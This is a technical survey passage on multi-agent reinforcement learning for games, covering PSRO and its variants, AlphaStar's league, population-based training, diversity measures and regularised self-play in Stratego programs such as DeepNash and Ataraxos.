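Every pass through the algorithm requires a complete reinforcement learning run for each player. In the basic version, each run starts from scratch, so the new policy has to relearn skills its predecessors already had. The meta-game table also grows with the square of the population. In *Self-Play PSRO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) played 3,000 games for each pairing in their neural-network experiments with PSRO. At that rate, filling a table with 30 policies on each side takes 2.7 million games.

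Reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response, which makes the stopping rule less reliable. The algorithm stops when training fails to find a policy that beats the current solution, even if one exists. In that case, an estimate of exploitability based on the same training run will be too low.

The number of steps can also be very large. Double oracle with exact best responses must finish, because a game has a finite number of deterministic policies and each step adds at least one. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. A player with two actions at each of six information sets, as in Kuhn poker, has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies, and one with 20 such information sets has over a million.

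Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that double oracle sometimes has to work through a large share of a game's strategies. In their main example, two players each choose a number, and the player with the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both choose the largest number allowed. But a best response to opponents who choose numbers up to 50 is never higher than 51, so the largest number in the population rises by at most one per step. The players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's digits, so a game with few rules can have a very large range of numbers. With 20 digits there are about a million numbers, and double oracle starting from random choices needs at least 350,000 steps on average.

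In this example the best responses and the solutions of the table are unique at every step, so a better way of breaking ties wouldn't help. For tree-shaped games such as poker, Zhang and Sandholm's proofs always assume the least helpful starting policies and tie-breaking. The two researchers leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow in such games without all of these assumptions. They say that in practice, tens or hundreds of steps have been enough to produce strong play even in very large games.

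Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that solves the table using only its results, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or first has to add every deterministic policy. In some of these games, a rule with access to the full game would reach equilibrium in a few steps.

### Training several policies at once

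*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) reduces training time by training policies in parallel. It arranges the policies in levels and trains each one against the solution of the meta-game formed by all the levels below. When the lowest policy still in training stops improving, the program freezes it and starts a new one at the top. The next-lowest policy, which has already had a lot of training, then finishes training against frozen policies only, so the method keeps PSRO's guarantee of convergence.

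Some earlier parallel versions of PSRO lack that guarantee. One of them, Rectified PSRO, trains each policy only against those it already beats or ties. McAleer, Fox and colleagues show how it fails in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, which beats each of the other three but wins only 0.4 points. Ordinary PSRO reaches an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, finds that the fourth move beats it, and switches to that move entirely. In Rectified PSRO, the rock policy trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors, where rock earns 0.5 and the fourth move only 0.4. The same happens with paper and scissors. Rectified PSRO therefore never adds the fourth move, and training stops at a mixture with an exploitability of 0.4.

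Pipeline PSRO beat all existing programs at Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of Stratego. Those programs were weak opponents, since they could not beat even intermediate human players. The method also saves time, but it does not reduce the number of policies that training has to produce.

### Mixing at each information set

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) reduces the number of policies needed. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has two stored policies, both of which bet every King and check every Queen. One also bluffs with every Jack and calls with every Queen if the opponent bets, while the other never does either. At equilibrium, a first player who always bets the King bluffs with 1/3 of Jacks and calls with 2/3 of Queens. PSRO draws one policy per hand, so any mix of these two bluffs with Jacks at the same rate as it calls with Queens, and PSRO needs at least one more policy.

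*XDO* (2021) describes a method that lets a player at each information set take any action that at least one stored policy would take there, and then solves the resulting smaller game. The player can bluff like one policy and call like another, at whatever frequencies are best. The number of steps is at most the number of information sets, rather than the number of deterministic policies.

The smaller game is still a full game with hidden information, and solving it is much harder than solving a payoff table. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) finds that XDO needs exponentially many samples in the worst case, because it repeatedly halves its error tolerance as it adds policies. The paper's alternative computes new best responses at regular intervals. In a sequential version of Blotto, a resource-allocation game, XDO was still significantly more exploitable than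 this alternative after visiting more than a million information sets.

### Choosing safer mixtures and better additions

No stored policy can exploit PSRO's solution, but the solution's exploitability in the full game can rise from one step to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) introduces Anytime PSRO, which looks for the mixture of stored policies that does best against its worst-case opponent. It trains an opponent to exploit the current mixture while adjusting the weights to make exploitation harder. Apart from training errors, the resulting mixture's exploitability never rises from one step to the next.

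If the population in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper, PSRO always plays paper. Its exploitability is 1 because scissors beats it every game. Anytime PSRO instead plays the least exploitable mixture, which is paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Against this mixture, scissors wins 2/3 of games and loses 1/3, while paper wins 1/3 and ties the rest, so an opponent gains 1/3 of a point per game with either. Stopping early is therefore much less risky with Anytime PSRO, although it still has to add scissors to reach equilibrium.

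Self-Play PSRO adds stochastic policies to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a single policy that plays each move a third of the time would complete the population, whereas a population of deterministic policies needs all three. McAleer, Wang and colleagues therefore train an extra policy against the opponent's best response while that best response is still learning. They add the extra policy's average over training to the population, alongside the usual best response. In Leduc poker, Self-Play PSRO had much lower exploitability than PSRO and Anytime PSRO from the first step.

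The extra policy may not be useful, though, and it makes the best weights harder to learn. McAleer, Wang and colleagues found that Self-Play PSRO tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. They switched to Anytime PSRO partway through to limit this, but had no principled rule for when to switch.

Several variants from 2026 also change how new policies enter the population. Global PSRO, the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, trains a batch of candidates against different mixtures of the stored policies. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be if that candidate joined. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the best response it trained while making that estimate. To limit computation, one network represents all the candidates and takes the opponent mixture as an input.

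Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the methods on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, giving each the same number of training steps. The figures are estimates of the exploitability of the best mixture of each population, for the 13-card version.

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with an equilibrium of the table | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
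| Best rival at each point | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

The best rival, a version of NeuPL, also uses one network for the whole population, so sharing a network doesn't explain Global PSRO's lead. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the benefit in smaller games. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did about as well as Global PSRO and sometimes slightly better, because a few policies soon cover most of such a small game. The results come from only four runs per method. Also, the best mixture of a population may not be the one a finished agent would play.

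Other recent work changes the best-response step. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play needed for training, while *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate policies that people can read. Global PSRO's lead in the Goofspiel comparison doesn't show that a population is necessary, because the other methods tested were all forms of PSRO. Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy-gradient methods without a population could match or beat earlier population methods.

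## Leagues of agents and the loss of diversity

PSRO usually trains its policies one after another, which would take too long in a game such as StarCraft II. Its two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only the enemy units near their own. DeepMind therefore trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in a league of agents that all learned at the same time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's official online service, and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

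### Main agents and exploiters

A StarCraft player commands one of three races, which have different units and buildings. The AlphaStar league had twelve learning agents, four for each race: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were the ones that later played against people. The training program regularly froze a copy of each agent and kept it as an opponent for the others. The league produced almost 900 of these copies in 44 days.

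| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen copies (50%), past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Main agents only | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
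| League exploiter | All frozen copies | When it beats every copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither has to play well overall. In Kuhn poker, an exploiter that folds every Queen would do poorly against most opponents, but it would push a main agent that bets only Kings to start bluffing.

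A reset returns an exploiter to the network it started from, which was trained to imitate human games. Without resets, an exploiter might keep refining one attack. A frozen copy from before the reset stays in the league, so the main agents still have to defend against the old attack while the exploiter looks for another.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

With the equal weights of fictitious play, a strong agent would spend most of its games beating opponents it has already mastered. AlphaStar's league used prioritised fictitious self-play, which takes win rates into account. If the learning agent beats frozen copy B with probability *x*_B, it meets B with probability

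*f*(*x*_B) / Σ_C *f*(*x*_C)

where the sum covers every copy it could face. The default weighting is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, and a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents can use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of four opponents.

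| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when a single exploiter has found a flaw. Suppose an agent beats 899 copies 95 per cent of the time but wins only 20 per cent of games against one exploiter. With equal weights, it would meet that exploiter in about one game in 900, so those losses would barely affect its overall win rate. With the squared weighting, it would meet the exploiter in 22 per cent of its games.

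### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in shorter runs on one map, with both sides playing the same race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents. They rated the agents by Elo, which is based on game results, and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
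|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal weights | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play lost, on average, more than half its games against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble. This forgetting may not show up in a rating. Plain self-play was rated only 21 points below the best method, so by rating alone, training against past versions looks almost useless.

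Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised a score for how well the whole league does against other leagues, when each side uses its best mixture of agents, from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may have favoured agents that had trained against similar opponents. Exploiters took up three quarters of the full league's hardware, because they made up nine of its twelve agents and every agent used the same amount.

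A later method trains exploiters to pursue specified goals. According to *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league.

### How human games kept strategies varied

In self-play, an agent can abandon a good strategy because it is hard to learn. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since it hasn't yet learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well.

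DeepMind therefore started every agent from a network trained to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, it penalised the agents for moving far from that network's action probabilities. The main agents also sometimes received a reward for following a build order (the first 20 units and buildings) from a randomly chosen human game. This reward encouraged them to keep using openings they would otherwise have dropped.

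In the shorter runs, agents that used no human data reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. The imitation network scored 936 without reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning from that network raised the score only to 1,020, but adding the penalty raised it to 1,400 and adding the build orders raised it to 1,540. Most of the improvement over imitation thus came from continuing to use human data during training. Because AlphaStar was trained with this data, any resemblance between its openings and human ones is not evidence that self-play would discover them unaided.

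### Population-based training

Population-based training uses a group of agents to tune the learning process. Each agent trains by reinforcement learning with its own settings, such as the size of its updates. From time to time, weaker agents copy stronger ones and make small random changes to the copied settings, so good settings spread through the population while training continues.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used this method for Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Two teams try to carry off each other's flag on a map that changes every game, and each player sees only their own view. The researchers trained 30 agents together in teams of two, usually matching agents of similar strength.

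The result of a five-minute game gives little information about which of thousands of actions were good. Agents that learned by self-play from this result alone made no progress. Each agent in the population therefore had its own reward values for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximise these rewards, and agents whose rewards led to wins were more likely to be copied.

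The program periodically compared each agent with another drawn from the population. If one was clearly more likely to win, based on their ratings, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward values and settings. Most copied values had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before it could change again. Over the course of training, the reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score roughly doubled.

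### Comparing the agents with people

In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. The agents succeeded in 80 per cent of their tagging attempts, compared with 48 per cent for humans, and responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. Humans were better at long range. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did.

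Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses. On a single fixed map, they needed six hours to learn to win consistently, which they did by charting the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On changing maps, they won only 25 per cent of games, even after a total of twelve hours of practice.

The researchers also compared how the agents and the human players behaved. They cut recorded games into two-second pieces, and a neural network compressed the events in each piece into a short list of numbers. A clustering method sorted these lists into 32 types of behaviour, such as defending the home base or following a teammate. Counting how often each type occurred gave every kind of player a set of frequencies. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are two players' frequencies for behaviour *i*, the Hellinger distance between them is

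√(1 − Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ))

The distance between two players is 0 if their behaviours have identical frequencies and 1 if they share no behaviours. If one player splits their time equally between attack and defence and another attacks 80 per cent of the time and defends the rest, the distance is about 0.23.

The agents' behaviour frequencies were closest to those of humans after 200,000 training games, although training continued to 450,000. Following a teammate was common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while base defence became more common towards the end. But frequencies over whole games don't show whether two players act alike in the same situation. For example, a team may defend more because it is several flags ahead.

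### How a population becomes uniform

Copying winners spreads good settings but removes variety. If each of the 13 reward values has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, about half of all copies inherit every value unchanged. Lineages also disappear. If 30 equally good agents copied one another at random, all of them would descend from a single original agent after 841 copies on average, or about 28 per agent. Favouring winners would normally speed this up.

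The descendants continue to learn and may drift apart, but they start from the same network. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation of their method. AlphaStar's league was partly protected against this loss of diversity because its exploiters had different opponents from the main agents and returned to the network trained on human games when reset.

A population can also contain policies that make different moves but get the same results. In Kuhn poker, one equilibrium strategy for the first player never bets, while another bets a quarter of the time with a Jack and three quarters of the time with a King. Both lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against an equilibrium opponent. Whether they count as diverse depends on whether the diversity measure compares moves or results.

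Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, use a measure based on behaviour. The distance from policy π to policy π′ is the average, over the information sets that π reaches, of

Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) log [π(*a* | *s*) / π′(*a* | *s*)]

This sum is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π is the Kuhn poker strategy that never bets and π′ is the one that sometimes does, the divergence at the first decision, using natural logarithms, is 0.29 for the Jack, 0 for the Queen and 1.39 for the King, or 0.56 on average. A new policy's contribution to a population's diversity is its distance from the nearest mixture of the stored policies.

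A measure based on the payoff table ignores the moves. Let **m** list a new policy's average results against each stored opponent, and let **m**ₖ do the same for stored policy *k*. The new policy's contribution is then

min over *w* of ‖Σₖ *w*ₖ**m**ₖ − **m**‖

where the weights *w*ₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is the distance from the new policy's results to the closest results that a mixture of stored policies can produce. If the only stored opponent plays the Kuhn equilibrium, the distance between the two strategies above is zero.

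### Cycles and open-ended learning

Because strategies can beat one another in cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, in a 2019 paper on open-ended learning, judging the population as a whole and giving agents new objectives as the population grows. They also introduced the gamescape, the set of results that mixtures of a population can produce.

Balduzzi and colleagues' measure of effective diversity counts only wins between policies that the meta-game's equilibrium uses. For rock, paper and scissors it equals 1/3, because a third of the pairings at equilibrium produce a win for the first player. If one policy beats all the others, effective diversity is zero, however many policies the population contains. They trained with Rectified PSRO, the parallel method that can miss a useful strategy.

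How much variety a population needs depends on how many cycles the game contains. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared real games to a spinning top, where height represents a strategy's overall strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest play, so a population would need the most variety at middling levels, where an agent can otherwise cycle among strategies without getting stronger.

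AlphaStar's league partly fits this picture. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the gap arises because main agents were a minority. If they were a quarter of the frozen copies, as they were of the learning agents, about one in 9,000 groups of three main agents formed a cycle, compared with one in 38 groups that included an exploiter. The main agents had also trained to beat their predecessors, so the count doesn't show how many cycles exist among strong strategies that the league never found.

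### When different results don't help

A larger gamescape doesn't necessarily make a population safer. Yao and colleagues prove this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player has three extra moves: strong rock, strong paper and strong scissors. Each also beats its ordinary version. The first player has stored scissors, strong rock and strong paper, while the second has stored only rock and paper. The table shows the first player's results, including those of two candidates for the next addition.

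| First player's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Strong scissors gets the same results as scissors against the stored opponents, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The half-and-half candidate enlarges the gamescape because no mixture of the stored strategies gets the same results. A method that rewards payoff diversity would add this candidate, even though strong rock does at least as well as the candidate against every move.

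With the original three strategies, the first player can guarantee an average of 0.2 points per game. The second player's rock and paper both lose a point to strong paper, so the least exploitable pair of mixtures has an exploitability of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.40. Adding strong scissors raises the first player's guarantee to 1/3 and lowers exploitability to 0.33. Adding the half-and-half candidate instead leaves exploitability at 0.40. The payoff table doesn't show the value of strong scissors because it has no column for an opponent who plays scissors.

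Yao and colleagues instead propose enlarging the set of available mixtures, and prove that this never raises the exploitability of the best mixture, though it may not lower it. Both candidates introduce a new move, so comparing their behavioural diversity alone would not show which is better. The method Yao and colleagues tested therefore trains each new policy both to win and to behave differently, with an adjustable weight on the second goal.

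In Leduc poker, this method reduced exploitability more than PSRO, Pipeline PSRO or Rectified PSRO did. In an eight-card version of Goofspiel, it won 58 per cent of games against PSRO, 63 per cent against Pipeline PSRO and 64 per cent against Rectified PSRO. Rectified PSRO won only 39 per cent against ordinary PSRO, so trying to promote diversity seems to have made it worse there. The best weight on behavioural difference varied between games, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

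### Recent tests

In the 2026 tests of Global PSRO, variety among the candidates was not enough on its own, because choosing among them at random lost much of the benefit in smaller games.

Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent without a population. It beat an earlier learning agent 22–1, with the one loss due to a connection failure. The earlier agent had trained in a population of three models and had also learned from expert games. The result doesn't show whether the population helped, because the two agents had different networks and rewards, and Straka and colleagues did not test their own agent with a population.

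Straka and colleagues found a way to keep some of the agent's past with little extra computation. In matches, they used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations instead of the latest parameters. After the first few thousand iterations, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint in three large runs, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that averaging preserves skills against opponents the latest network no longer meets, but they have not established why it works.

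## Self-play with regularisation instead of a population

A population keeps old policies available during later training. Regularisation instead tackles cycling directly, with a penalty that keeps the policy random or close to a reference policy. If the penalty is strong enough relative to the size of the updates, the latest policy can converge instead of circling the equilibrium. Developers can then use the final network without storing earlier ones or learning their average.

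### Magnetic mirror descent

Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2023. In the form that Rudolph and colleagues give, the next policy πₜ₊₁ at an information set is the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(*a*)*q*(*a*) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The sum is the average value of the policy's actions, where *q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* against the opponent's current play. On its own, this term would move the policy straight to a best response. The middle term is the KL divergence from a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often the policy that chooses every action with equal probability. A larger α keeps the policy closer to ρ. The last term penalises distance from the current policy πₜ, so a smaller η means smaller steps.

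Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

πₜ₊₁(*a*) ∝ [πₜ(*a*) × ρ(*a*)^(αη) × exp(η*q*(*a*))]^(1/(1 + αη))

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 0 this is the multiplicative weights rule, which drifts toward extreme policies.

With two actions and an even magnet, the update is easier to follow in log-odds. If a player chooses heads with probability *p*, let *x* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50 per cent and positive above it. The update is then

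*x* ← (*x* + ηΔ)/(1 + αη)

where Δ is how much more heads earns than tails. The payoff pushes *x* up or down, and the division then shrinks it toward zero. Repeated at every step, this shrinking can outweigh the slight outward drift that makes ordinary updates spiral away from equilibrium.

### Quantal response equilibrium

The log-odds stop changing when *x* = Δ/α. For any number of actions and an even magnet, the equivalent condition is

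π(*a*) = exp(*q*(*a*)/α) / Σ_b exp(*q*(*b*)/α)

If every player's policy satisfies this condition against the others' policies, those policies form a logit quantal response equilibrium. Players choose better actions more often, but they never rule out the worse ones. The parameter α is called the temperature. When it is very high, players choose almost evenly among their actions, and as it approaches zero, they almost always choose the best ones.

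Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 3 points if both choose heads, wins 1 if both choose tails, and loses 1 otherwise. The column player loses whatever the row player wins, and vice versa. If row plays heads with probability *p* and column with probability *q*, row earns 4*q* − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. These are equal when *q* is 1/3. The same calculation for column gives *p* = 1/3, so at the Nash equilibrium both players choose heads a third of the time.

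At temperature 1, row plays heads with probability 0.466 and column with probability 0.311. Against this column player, row earns an average of 0.243 points with heads and 0.379 with tails. The difference is small, so row chooses tails only exp(0.136), or about 1.15, times as often as heads. The difference is larger for column, which loses an average of 0.864 points with heads and 0.068 with tails, so column chooses tails 2.2 times as often as heads.

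| Temperature | Row plays heads | Column plays heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.023 |
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The penalty therefore makes learning more stable but biases the answer. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but also weakens the damping. Near the equilibrium at temperature 1, with η = 0.1 and both players updating at once, each step shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 8 per cent on average. Without the penalty, the distance grows by about 0.9 per cent per step. At temperature 0.1 it still shrinks, but only by about 0.1 per cent per step, and doubling η to 0.2 makes the players spiral outward again, although steps of that size are stable at temperature 1. A training run that lowers the temperature therefore also has to reduce its step size.

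### Regularised Nash Dynamics and DeepNash

Another way to remove the bias is to keep the penalty's strength constant and move the reference policy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an algorithm called Regularised Nash Dynamics. It builds the penalty into the reward. When a player takes action *a* and the opponent takes action *b*, the player's reward *r* becomes

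*r* − α log[π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)] + α log[π′(*b*)/ρ′(*b*)]

where π′ and ρ′ are the opponent's policy and reference policy. Suppose α is 0.2 and a player chooses heads 90 per cent of the time, while the reference is an even choice. Every heads then costs the player an extra 0.12 points and every tails earns an extra 0.32. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amounts, so the game stays zero-sum.

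The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards using the current reference policies.
2. Let both policies learn in the changed game until they settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference policies.

In step 2, each action's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the action's advantage over the policy's average. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that, with the changed rewards, the policies' KL divergence from a unique resting point keeps falling. The resting points from successive rounds converge to an equilibrium of the original game, although the resting point of a single round is not yet one.

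They illustrate this with matching pennies, starting from reference policies that choose heads 99.9 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2, the matching player settles on 89.6 per cent heads in the first round and the other player on 26.3 per cent. Solving for the next two resting points gives about 47 per cent for the matching player and 39 per cent for the other, then 48 and 50 per cent. After three rounds, both players are close to the even mix that ordinary gradient updates circle around.

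Perolat and colleagues applied the method to Stratego with a neural network program called DeepNash. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 10⁶⁶ ways, then tries to capture the enemy flag. DeepNash learned without human games and did no search during play. Its policy kept making rare blunders because a softmax gives every action some probability. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed very unlikely actions and rounded the remaining probabilities, both late in training and during play. This improves results, but the finished program no longer chooses actions at exactly the frequencies the learning rule produced, and the change may also remove actions that a good player should take very occasionally.

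In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it third in the site's rankings. This was a large advance on earlier Stratego programs, but the ranking is weaker evidence of its strength against top human players than it appears. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* notes that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

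### A test on five games

Magnetic mirror descent closely resembles ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO. PPO also maximises expected return and limits the size of each update, and developers usually add an entropy bonus, which acts much like a pull toward a magnet policy that gives every action equal probability. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO's bad reputation in games with hidden information came from poor tuning. Developers often started from settings for single-agent problems, which use much weaker entropy bonuses.

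To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in under two minutes for five fairly large games. One was Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice they can only partly see. The others were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with hidden moves. The games have from 6 million to 27 million information sets, compared with the 936 that Fan and Farina count in Leduc poker.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. PPO, the related PPG, and magnetic mirror descent are generic policy-gradient methods. The others were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, Regularised Nash Dynamics and ESCHER, a neural version of the regret-based methods used in many poker programs. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds, so that the results would not depend on lucky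 first runs. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and Regularised Nash Dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was far behind in every game. PSRO also did poorly, except that some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in 3×3 Dark Hex. This makes sense because the first player has a winning deterministic strategy in that game, so PSRO needs to find only one good policy instead of the mixture of policies it needs in the other games. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

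This is strong evidence that a single learner with a well-chosen penalty can be a better starting point than PSRO or neural fictitious self-play in their original forms. Rudolph and colleagues do not claim more than that. They did not test the dozens of later variants, four of their five games are similar to one another, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. The step limit probably hurts PSRO most, since it must divide the steps among many best responses. The policy-gradient methods may also have had an advantage, because their initial entropy weight came from the 2023 paper on magnetic mirror descent, which had already tested that method on two of the five games.

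### Ataraxos

In games as large as Stratego, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, so the evidence comes from matches. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes Ataraxos, which learned Stratego by playing itself, with no population and no human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the same games.

Its developers start with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduce both during training. The setup network gets an entropy bonus. The move network's reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves, so having more legal moves doesn't make a piece more likely to be picked. The developers compare regularisation to a reserve of energy. The agent stayed weak if they reduced it too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but then its entropy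 collapsed, and it learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also searches before each move, which is difficult when most of the opponent's pieces are hidden. A separate belief network, trained on games between copies of the finished agent, proposes likely identities for those pieces. The program then does the following:

1. Draw many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
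2. Try each candidate move in those arrangements, using the move network to play both sides for up to 40 moves.
3. Average the move network's estimates of who is winning at the end of these lines.
4. Apply one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision, using the averages as the values *q*(*a*), and draw a move from the resulting probabilities.

The search therefore applies one more training update to a single decision. It took about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics processor. The developers measured its contribution by removing parts of it.

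| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the pull toward the reference policy | 2,174 |
| Search assuming the opponent sets up and moves at random | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1,733 |

A lead of 123 points corresponds to scoring about 67 per cent against the version without search. Removing the penalty for leaving the network's policy made search much worse than no search. The developers attribute this to overfitting, because the values come from the network's games against itself and may be wrong against other opponents. The benefit of the pull toward the reference policy is less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without it overlap.

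Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. According to AtaraxosAI's online archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt and could look for weaknesses throughout the series. He earned $100 for each win. These conditions make the match a better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, though it still does not measure exploitability. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then lost 38 of 40 games against the program.

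Training the networks took a week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four processors for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000. The paper estimates that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at similar prices. Part of the saving comes from a very fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash.

The method also worked in Barrage Stratego, which gives each player only eight pieces. Without search, the move network beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world over 50 games each. Its narrowest win was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games in which he could study its setups. Search therefore seems to widen the margin at Barrage, but the network can beat top players without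 it. The paper doesn't report a match in the full game between a top player and the network without search.

Players noticed that Ataraxos placed its flag in a back corner more often than people do, used some common bluffs sparingly and tried others that people consider much too risky. These are players' impressions rather than measured frequencies.

### Generals.io

Straka and colleagues used an even simpler method for their Generals.io agent, with an entropy bonus as the only regularisation. They relied on PPO's clipping to limit the size of each update, without a separate KL penalty, and training stayed stable. They also tried regularising the agent toward several hand-written reference policies, but this worked no better than the entropy bonus.

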